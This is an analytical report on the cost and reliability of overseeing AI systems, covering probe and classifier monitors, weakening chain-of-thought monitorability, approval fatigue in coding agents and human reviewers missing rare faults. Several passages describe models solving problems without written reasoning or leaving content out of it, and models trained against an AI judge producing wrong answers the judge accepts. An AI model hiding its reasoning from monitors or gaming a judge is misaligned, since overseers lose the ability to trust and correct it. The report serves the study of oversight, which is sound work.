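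A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests, the same number as in the example above. The classifier blocks these answers automatically, so no reviewer spends five minutes on each. A false positive therefore mostly affects the customer who asked a harmless question, and Anthropic's oversight budget doesn't include that effect.

Outside testers found fewer serious weaknesses in the cheaper system, about 0.005 per thousand attempts compared with 0.019 for the baseline. Their tests took an estimated 1,736 hours, most of a person's working year, and those hours count toward the fixed cost F. Some of F recurs with every new model, because a probe reads the activations of one model and developers have to retrain it for the next.

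The fall in overhead also applies to a classifier that answers only one question, whether a conversation gives help with certain weapons. A company with ten such questions might need ten classifiers. At 0.8% each, they would add 8% overhead, unless one classifier could answer several questions at once.

### False positives in Google DeepMind's tests

Requests for help with cyberattacks are harder to detect than requests about weapons because programmers and security staff write harmless prompts that look much like harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues built probes to recognise cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google now uses probes of this kind in its products.

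A probe's design affects its false positive rate. If it scores every token and a single high score is enough to flag a prompt, long harmless prompts are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If the probe wrongly flags one token in 100,000, a harmless prompt of 2,000 tokens has about a 2% chance of being flagged. Probes therefore usually combine the scores of neighbouring tokens. Cunningham and colleagues average them over 16 tokens in training, and the Google DeepMind researchers' preferred probe uses the highest average over any 10 neighbouring tokens.

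The table compares several monitors on harmless prompts and on short attack requests. The three Gemini models acted as monitors by following written instructions. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses language models to search for better programs, and here it searched for better probe designs.

| Monitor | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Attack requests missed |
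|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 14.8% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 16.0% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 13.7% |
| Researchers' preferred probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 5.4% | 6.6% | 9.7% |

The better probes performed about as well as Flash and Pro, at a tiny fraction of the cost. But every monitor flagged harmless security prompts at many times the rate for ordinary coding prompts, so the false positive rate depends on the mix of prompts. With the preferred probe, a million ordinary coding prompts produce about 7,000 false positives. If a tenth of those prompts are replaced with harmless security questions, the number rises to 13,000. A company that gains security customers can therefore see its review work almost double even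 if its monitor, system and total traffic stay the same.

The same effect makes escalation less efficient than it first appears, because the harmless cases that a cheap monitor passes on are the ones that look suspicious. At a 1% pass-on rate, a million harmless cases a day leave 10,000 for Flash to check. If Flash flags 14% of those, as it did with harmless security prompts, people receive 1,400 cases a day and need 117 hours to review them. If Flash flagged only 0.3%, as it does in ordinary traffic, they would receive 30.

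Escalating uncertain cases to Flash still helped. The researchers let the probe decide when its score was very high or very low, and sent the other prompts to Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and the combination could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error margins overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. The error measure counted a percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a percentage point of missed attacks, because attacks are rare and the researchers wanted almost never to flag an ordinary user.

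Probes trained only on short prompts often did badly on very long ones, of up to a million tokens. Training on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted into the chips' memory. Better probe designs were nearly as accurate when trained only on short prompts. Training each design 100 times and keeping the best version also helped, but much less than improving the design.

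### Whether the monitor must grow with the system

A monitor with a narrow task doesn't seem to need to grow with the model it guards. Anthropic used Haiku-sized classifiers to guard Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. If the classifier stays the same size as the model grows, its share of the total computing shrinks. A classifier with 4 billion parameters adds 15% to the computing of a 27-billion-parameter model but only 1.5% to that of a model ten times as large. A probe's share also shrinks, because widening a model's layers adds parameters faster than activations. A more capable monitor isn't always better. In the Google DeepMind tests, pairing the probe with Flash worked better than pairing it with Pro at every level of spending, even though the comparison excluded the cost of Pro's reasoning.

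Monitoring agents for any kind of misbehaviour is more demanding, because the monitor has to understand the work well enough to notice what is wrong with it. Developers often use their best models for this. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that monitors, often built from developers' own internal models, are now the main oversight of agents working inside those companies. If a developer always monitors its newest model with an equally large one, the monitoring cost per token read stays the same relative to the cost of running the model, but the bill rises with each more expensive generation.

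A weaker monitor can make up for some of the difference by working longer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, published by OpenAI researchers in December 2025, found that weak monitors caught more of a stronger agent's misbehaviour when they used more computing on each case. They gained most if they could read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The paper also found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing overall. Choosing the smaller model therefore moves part of the cost of oversight into the cost of running the system, where it is easy to overlook. If this choice added 5% to the running cost, that would be about six times the estimated overhead of Anthropic's latest classifiers.

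All of this assumes that the written reasoning contains the evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. In the OpenAI study, reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not materially reduce monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) found that models were typically monitorable on tasks they could not do without written reasoning, but warned that this might not last.

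By late 2026, models could solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. AISI tested this by giving models mathematics problems and not letting them write any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems estimated to take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without instructions.

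*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. In a personal comment in May, Jordan Taylor had described oversight as "pretty decent", since people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehaved, but he expected it to get harder as capabilities grew. Better behaviour may offset some of this. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor, in which case there would be fewer faults to find, though each would be harder to catch.

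Using a larger model as the monitor is a poor remedy for missing evidence. If a model works out a plan without writing it down, even a perfect monitor sees only the resulting actions. It may still catch a harmful one, but with less evidence and less warning. Lower costs can also be misleading, because when a model writes half as much reasoning, both the model and the monitor cost less to run, but the monitor becomes less useful.

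When a model's written reasoning becomes harder to monitor, developers can read its internal activity instead. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has shifted towards tools for present-day safety work. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the team's tools translate activations into text. Anthropic already bases production monitors on these tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

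A probe costs much less than a transcript reader, but the probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind look for one known kind of content, and developers had thousands of labelled examples to train them on. Unwritten plans to deceive are much harder to label. A tool that turns activations into text also creates more text, which another model or a person then has to read. Monitoring activations instead of transcripts would probably move more of the cost from running the monitor to building it and checking that it works. Nobody has published an estimate of how much that costs.

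Checking whether a model's reasoning is still readable is comparatively cheap. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* describes an automated rater that scores existing transcripts on legibility (how easily someone can follow the reasoning) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it includes). Developers can run it on each new version of a model to see whether a change in training has made the reasoning less useful to monitors. The rater measures only how a model reasons by default, so it would not detect a model that hides its reasoning on particular occasions. The researchers also advise against training models to score well on it, because of the risk of over-optimisation.

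### Anthropic's measurements of oversight and compute

In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish information about how much of its own work it can oversee. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring three things: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people can oversee agents on the company's systems and intervene in what they do, and how the company divides up its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that oversight needs to be measured separately partly because agents now delegate dozens of tasks to other agents. One request from an employee can therefore produce many transcripts, and a monitor that reads only the first agent's transcript misses most of the work. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to check such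 figures.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, and that research driven by AI systems used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

The 6% is a share of research compute, so it doesn't measure the cost of monitoring. A monitor that checks customers' conversations runs alongside the model that serves them, and its compute normally counts as part of providing the service. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes how companies should record their compute, and its example log lists monitoring separately from both research and serving customers.

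Suppose a company spends 40 units of compute on research and 60 on serving customers. If safety work takes 6% of the research compute, it uses 2.4 units. If monitoring adds 1% to the compute used to serve customers, it uses another 0.6 units, which the 6% figure doesn't include. The company could therefore double its monitoring or stop it without changing the published figure. A large safety experiment would raise the figure even if the company monitored no more actions than before.

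Some monitoring of Anthropic's own research agents may fall within the 6%, but the figure doesn't separate it from other safety work. The figure also leaves out wages, and in the million-action example people cost four times as much as the computing. It covers only a single week, so it cannot show a trend. To find out whether monitoring is getting cheaper, outsiders would need to know how much compute the monitors use, how much work they check and how many cases they send to people over the same period.

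## How much human attention deployed agents take

Most of the people who oversee deployed agents are their users. They approve commands, answer questions, interrupt an agent that is going wrong and read what it has produced, usually while doing other work. Bills for labels and computing don't include their time, but in the formula for the total cost it is the term N·q·h, which is often the largest. Anthropic published two studies of this oversight in 2026, one in which people intervened less often in each session with an agent and another in which employees were running out of attention.

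### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default made users approve actions before it took them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions and nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the data themselves, so Claude judged how complex each task was and whether a person was involved. The researchers could follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but they saw the customers' agents only one action at a time.

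A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened a little.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% | over 40% |
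| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom and also interrupted it more. This makes sense because users who approve every step can refuse a bad one before it happens, while users who let the agent run have to interrupt it to stop one.

Suppose a session has 20 turns of 10 actions each, and users without full auto-approval approve every action. New users average 160 approvals and one interruption per session, and experienced users average 120 approvals and 1.8 interruptions. If an approval takes five seconds and an interruption two minutes, the average time spent per session falls by about a tenth, from a little over 15 minutes to a little under 14, even though interruptions nearly double.

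Anthropic attributes the extra interruptions to experienced users actively monitoring the agent, which is probably part of the explanation. But only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. The accounts in the auto-approval comparison were at most five months old, so users who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. They may have been more willing than most to trust an agent from the beginning.

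Among Anthropic staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with the rise in interruptions per turn, because a better agent may finish a job in fewer turns. If people interrupt 9% of turns, a 60-turn session averages 5.4 interruptions, and a 37-turn session averages 3.3. Also, the per-turn figures compare new users with experienced ones, while the per-session figures follow a single company over time.

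The 39% fall per session reduces the total only if the number of sessions grows by less than 64%. Growth could easily exceed that, since the tool had just become twice as good at the hardest jobs.

People were also less involved in complex work. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of the actions the customers' agents took on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps, so the agent gets the least step-by-step supervision on the tasks that are hardest to check afterwards.

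### More output than anyone can read

In the second study, Wilmers and colleagues found six hours of agent work for every hour that employees worked. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, explains that this ratio counts only agents that employees direct themselves and leaves out fleets that run on their own. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary.

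The researchers also estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents wrote, at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) compares these reading times with a 40-hour week.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
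| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

In the non-technical departments, reading everything the agents write would take about half the working week. For engineers, it would take more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who spent a full day each week reading could cover less than 2% of the output. Nobody would check a program by reading every message its author typed while writing it, and much of the agents' output doesn't need reading either, but a person or a tool still has to pick out the 2% that matters.

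*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that an agent was waiting for human input during about 80% of the elapsed time in sessions. An idle agent costs little, and Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Still, the waiting shows that human time, not computing, limits how much the agents get done.

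Managing agents has become a distinct kind of work, which Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work. Its share of employees' Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22%. If the total number of sessions also doubled over the same period, the number spent on meta-work more than quadrupled. Meta-work includes writing specifications for runs with several agents, setting one agent to review another's work and giving agents performance reviews. Some employees have built agents that sort through other agents' requests. These tools may save attention later, but someone has to build and maintain them.

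Combining figures from the two studies shows how engineers can run out of attention even as each session needs less of it. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that commits (saved changes to a codebase) per engineer rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Suppose that the number of sessions grew about as much, that an engineer used to start 10 a day, and that each intervention takes three minutes.

| | Before | After |
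|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 10 | 50 |
| Interventions per session | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Interventions per day | 54 | 165 |
| Hours of intervention per day | 2.7 | 8.3 |

Intervening now fills the engineer's whole working day. To get back to 2.7 hours, the engineer could intervene only about once per session. This is an illustration rather than a measurement, because the fall in interventions came before the rise in commits, and interventions may have become rarer since. Each intervention may also have become longer, if the remaining questions are the difficult ones.

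### Code review at other companies

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Steering can mean writing one sentence of instructions or debugging for an afternoon, so the figure is a poor guide to hours worked. But it shows that removing people from the easy cases reduces their involvement only slightly. If a company used to involve people in every change and now involves them in 88%, but makes five times as many changes, people are involved in 4.4 times as many changes as before.

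In a study of more than 700 software firms, coding agents significantly increased how much code developers produced but not how much software companies shipped, according to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French account of the same finding, adds that review times rose by 49% and revision requests nearly doubled. The slower reviews took up all the time that developers had saved in writing the first draft.

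If these are turnaround times, they include the wait for a free reviewer, and the hours reviewers worked may have risen by more or less than 49%. Still, the result shows why the unit matters. Reviewers may now spend less time per line of code, because there are so many more lines, but they probably spend more time per unit of shipped software.

Anthropic's results look better, but they measure commits, which are not the same as shipped software. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* describes a comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters added much more code, and the company deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than human-written code. Engineers did not adopt agents at random, so some of the difference in output may come from differences between the two groups. The reversion rate is also limited evidence of quality, because people revert a change only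 after they notice a problem with it. If reviewers are short of time and miss more problems, agent-written code could be worse without being reverted more often.

### Why people miss rare faults

Reviewing a system may not get easier as it improves and makes fewer mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the people who supervise automated industrial plants. Automation does the routine work and leaves the operator to watch for rare failures and step in when one occurs. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises her point as automation leaving people with the monitoring role they are worst at. Automation also gives operators little chance to practise the skills they need when they step in.

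In visual searches, people miss more targets when targets are rare, because people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

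Suppose reviewers of an agent's work miss faults at the same rates. In the table's first case, 10% of the agent's outputs have a fault. In the second, the agent is ten times as reliable, and in the third, it also has ten times as much work.

| | Original agent | More reliable agent | More reliable agent, more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Faults | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
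| Faults missed | 160 | 30 | 300 |
| Reviews per fault caught | 12 | 143 | 143 |

The more reliable agent is still an improvement, because 30 faults get through instead of 160. But missed faults fell only fivefold, while total faults fell tenfold. At a minute per review, catching one fault now takes nearly two and a half hours instead of 12 minutes. If people then give the agent ten times as much work, they do ten times as much reviewing and miss almost twice as many faults as at the start.

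Finding a tool in a picture is very different from finding a mistake in a program, so the exact rates won't carry over. But programmers can also miss many faults, even when faults are common. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and had a coding agent write the solutions. A third of the solutions were correct, a third had a fault that an automatic check caught, and a third had a silent fault, which the check missed. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

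Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though the longer time includes fixing the fault. If careful checking adds three minutes to a six-minute task, a developer with 50 such tasks a day needs another two and a half hours.

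Everyone in this experiment knew faults were likely, because the agent visibly failed on a third of the tasks. A developer whose agent has been right for the past two weeks has less reason to check its work. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues in an earlier interview that once the system is doing a good job, "then I become mindless".

### Approvals that become routine

Approving an agent's commands is quicker than reading its code, but users do it dozens or hundreds of times a day. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine.

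To find out how careful users are, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. During each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

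The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing to lose, and people may take more care with their own files. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with an automated check that lets agents work for longer. But even if the true catch rate were several times higher, it would be poor for a safeguard that takes so much time. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds, users spend about 10 hours on prompts for every dangerous command they stop when the catch rate is 13.6%, and about 28 hours when it is 5%.

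Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users have cut the time they spend on approvals to almost nothing, but an unknown number of dangerous commands run without anyone reviewing them.

Routine approvals can also make an AI system worse if they are used to train it. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that if a developer trains on approvals as evidence of success, a tired overseer's approval counts as much as an alert one's. Training could then favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make later overseers even less careful. This is over-optimisation of a reward model, with the user as the flawed grader. They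 present it as a risk and do not measure how often it happens.

### Skills that fade

Overseers need to know the work as well as pay attention. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice at delegating doesn't seem to replace knowing how to program.

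Skills can weaken in people who already have them. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen during some examinations. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced the AI and 22.4% afterwards.

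A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload. If the AI caused the drop, it did so within months and in specialists with long experience. Such a loss is easy to overlook while the AI is running and does the most harm when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

No one has made a comparable measurement of people who supervise coding agents, but when Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, some worried about losing technical depth or becoming less able to supervise the AI. Mitchell and her co-authors recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. Doing so one day every two weeks would take 10% of a full-time employee's hours, which belong in the cost of oversight even though the employee isn't overseeing anything that day.

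Companies can also run short of people who ever learned the skill. Junior staff fell from 27% of new technical hires at Anthropic in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Hochstein observes that if the industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually have no senior ones. Hiring fewer juniors saves on wages this year, but companies may have to pay more for expert reviewers in ten years.

### Fewer and better-placed approvals

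Asking for approval less often to reduce approval fatigue would not achieve much on its own, judging by the testers, who refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. What people are asked to approve seems to matter more. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. Many of the plan rejections are probably about taste or efficiency rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans.

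In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier reviews most individual commands instead of the user and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. It allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those. Requiring the testers' approval as well would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but the testers would have had to answer every prompt.

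The classifier performs worse on real mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and usually the agent only had to retry and the user was unaffected. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

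Anthropic compared real-world sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose their mode, and those who approve actions manually may do so because their work is riskier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

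People who approve agents' actions could start with those that can't be undone. Anthropic judged that irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, made up only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took. At that rate, an agent that takes 40,000 actions a day would take 320 irreversible ones. Reviewing all 320 at three minutes each would take 16 hours, compared with 100 hours for reviewing a random 5% of all actions.

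Sorting actions one by one can miss harm that results from combining them, so *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes designing approvals around consequences. For example, an agent might have permission to read customer records and to upload files to a shared folder. Each action looks harmless and easy to reverse, but together they could publish the records. To catch this, the reviewer has to work out what the whole sequence will do, which takes longer than judging a single command.

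### Sampling and planted errors

Reviewing a random sample of fixed size limits the time people spend on oversight. A team that reads 200 outputs a week spends the same time whether its agents produce 10,000 or a million. Sampling works best for faults that are common and reversible, because a rare fault may never appear in the sample and people usually find faults only after the agent has acted. Faults are also, on average, as rare in a random sample as in the rest of the work, so sampling doesn't make it easier for reviewers to stay attentive.

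Planting known errors, called canaries, in an agent's output could help keep reviewers alert. If a reviewer normally sees one real fault in 1,000 outputs, 20 canaries raise the rate to about 2%. The share of canaries the reviewer catches also directly measures how well they are reviewing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends giving overseers who miss canaries a break, different work or more training. The idea is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it on people who supervise agents.

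A visible failure reminds a reviewer that the agent can be wrong, much as a canary (a deliberately planted fault) would once revealed. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues therefore gives some idea of how canaries would affect reviewers. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. Overall, they caught silent faults about equally often before and after a visible failure. With so few cases, the drop after one correct solution may be partly luck, but it suggests that the extra care wears off quickly and that canaries would have to be frequent.

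Telling people what they missed may work better. Participants resolved 28% of silent faults in the first round of three tasks. The researchers then showed them how their solutions had performed, and they resolved 51% in the second round. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since nobody did the second round without the feedback. Participants' confidence hardly changed.

Without such a test, a company cannot tell whether its reviewers are actually checking the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a record of only accept and reject decisions does not distinguish careful approval from rubber-stamping. Time spent is a better clue, and in the Python experiment so was time without typing, which made up 62% of the task when people resolved the fault and 43% when they missed it. The researchers learned nothing useful from heart rate or breathing and got no reliable signal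 from eye movements. Watching employees this closely is also workplace surveillance, and people who know they are being timed can inflate their recorded time by leaving the window open.

Another way to keep reviewers alert is to make them decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which this reduced people's reliance on AI recommendations. However, people preferred and trusted the designs that didn't require it. It also takes the most attention, because the person does much of the work the AI was supposed to save. It may suit a handful of important decisions a day, but not hundreds of commands.

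### Agents that ask when unsure

If an agent asked for help whenever it needed it, people would not have to watch it the rest of the time. The evidence from real use, as opposed to mathematical models, is encouraging but incomplete. Claude Code's requests for clarification are over twice as frequent in the hardest work as in the easiest, and in the hardest work they also outnumber users' interruptions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent can partly recognize its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The study did not test whether the questions prevented mistakes.

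Most of the agent's questions had little to do with safety. Of the times the agent stopped itself, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

Each question an agent asks interrupts the user, and agents are bad at conveying which questions are urgent. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein compared them to children who sound as alarmed when they want a juice box opened as when they have cut a finger. The user has to look at every request to find out whether it is urgent.

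Agents will also ask more questions per task if people keep giving them harder work. Suppose an agent asks one question on a simple task and two on a complex one, and the share of complex tasks grows from 10% to 50%. The average then rises from 1.1 questions per task to 1.5. If the number of tasks also grows fivefold, the user must answer almost seven times as many questions, even though the agent asks no more than before on either kind of task.

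## Whether more capable systems need more scrutiny

Engineers who direct agents are running out of attention largely because they give better agents more work. That doesn't show that a more capable system needs more scrutiny for the same amount of work. The argument for more scrutiny rests on three independent premises: people trust a more capable system with higher-stakes work, its work takes longer to check, and its mistakes are harder to spot.

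### Higher stakes

Suppose an agent that approves payments makes an error in 1% of its actions, and each error costs $1,000. If no one supervises the agent, the expected loss is $10 per action. Its successor makes errors half as often, so the owner lets it handle larger payments, and each error now costs $10,000. The expected loss without supervision is then 0.5% × $10,000, or $50 per action, which is five times as high even though the successor is twice as reliable.

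The extra $40 justifies more review only if review prevents some of the loss. Checking an action is worthwhile if

h < p · L · d

where h is the cost of one review, p is the chance of a fault, L is the loss from a fault, and d is the share of faults that reviewers catch in time.

| | Early agent | Successor, faults equally easy to catch | Successor, faults hard to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per action (p·L) | $10 | $50 | $50 |
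| Share of faults caught (d) | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Loss that one review prevents | $8 | $40 | $5 |

In the last column, the owner should pay less for a review than at the start, even though a fault costs five times as much. Reducing L may be a better use of the money. If the owner limits each payment so that a fault again costs $1,000, the expected loss falls to $5 without any review.

The premise fails if faults become rarer as fast as they become more expensive. If the loss from a fault (L) rises tenfold, its probability (p) has to fall from 1% to 0.1% to keep the expected loss at $10. The premise also fails if owners choose not to raise the stakes as the system becomes more capable.

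Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that human oversight of very powerful models will be too expensive to cover every action. Limited oversight will probably prevent harm in the average case, but it may miss rare failures that do great damage. The paper therefore discusses delegating oversight to cheaper AI judges, which can review far more actions but are less accurate and usually weaker than the system they oversee.

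### Work that takes longer to check

The first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which people can check in seconds. Catalini and colleagues argue that these products spread first because their output was easy to check, and that checking gets harder to afford as agents take on longer tasks.

| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
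|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the runaway risk zone, a company profits immediately from using agents unchecked, while other people may bear the losses later. Catalini and colleagues predict that this zone will grow, because computing keeps getting cheaper and human time does not.

A longer task doesn't necessarily take more time to check per unit of useful work. If one long contract replaces ten short ones and takes ten times as long to read as each of them, the total checking time stays the same. Checking time per unit of work rises if the parts of the work depend on one another, because they also have to be checked against each other. A 10-page report has 45 pairs of pages that could contradict each other, and a 100-page report has 4,950, or 110 times as many. To refute the claim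 that more capable systems need more scrutiny per unit of useful work, one would have to show that checking time grows no faster than the value of the work.

### Mistakes that look right

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve more than 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The same models then judged samples of the solutions without seeing the correct answers. The judges caught weak models' errors much more often than strong models' errors. Problem difficulty doesn't seem to explain this, because it had no consistent effect on how often the judges caught errors.

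The stronger model may still be safer to use. Suppose a weak model gets 40 of 100 problems wrong and a judge catches 80% of the errors, so 8 get through. If a stronger model gets 10 wrong and the judge catches only 40% of them, 6 get through. Undetected errors increase only if the share the judge misses grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks.

Training against a judge can make errors even more convincing. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics, using the approval of a fixed AI judge as the reward. In one case, the share of test answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. A judge accepted one answer in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

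Better judges were fooled less. Late in training, the best one accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the others accepted at least three-quarters. Wang asked whether this depends on the judge's own skill or on the gap between the judge and the model in training. The answer affects the cost of oversight, because a skilled judge could serve several generations of systems if its own skill matters, but developers would have to replace it with every generation if the gap matters. The extent to which judges were fooled correlated with their skill, but the 12 combinations of judge and model were too few to rule out the gap as the explanation.

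*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked for solutions to science problems that reach the right result by a shortcut and skip the analysis the problem was meant to test. AI judges tended to miss these shortcuts on problems beyond their own ability. Judges also differed in how many solutions they flagged. On the same 300 solutions, a Gemini and a Claude model each flagged about 26%, and GPT-5.2 flagged 46%.

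### When checking is easier than producing

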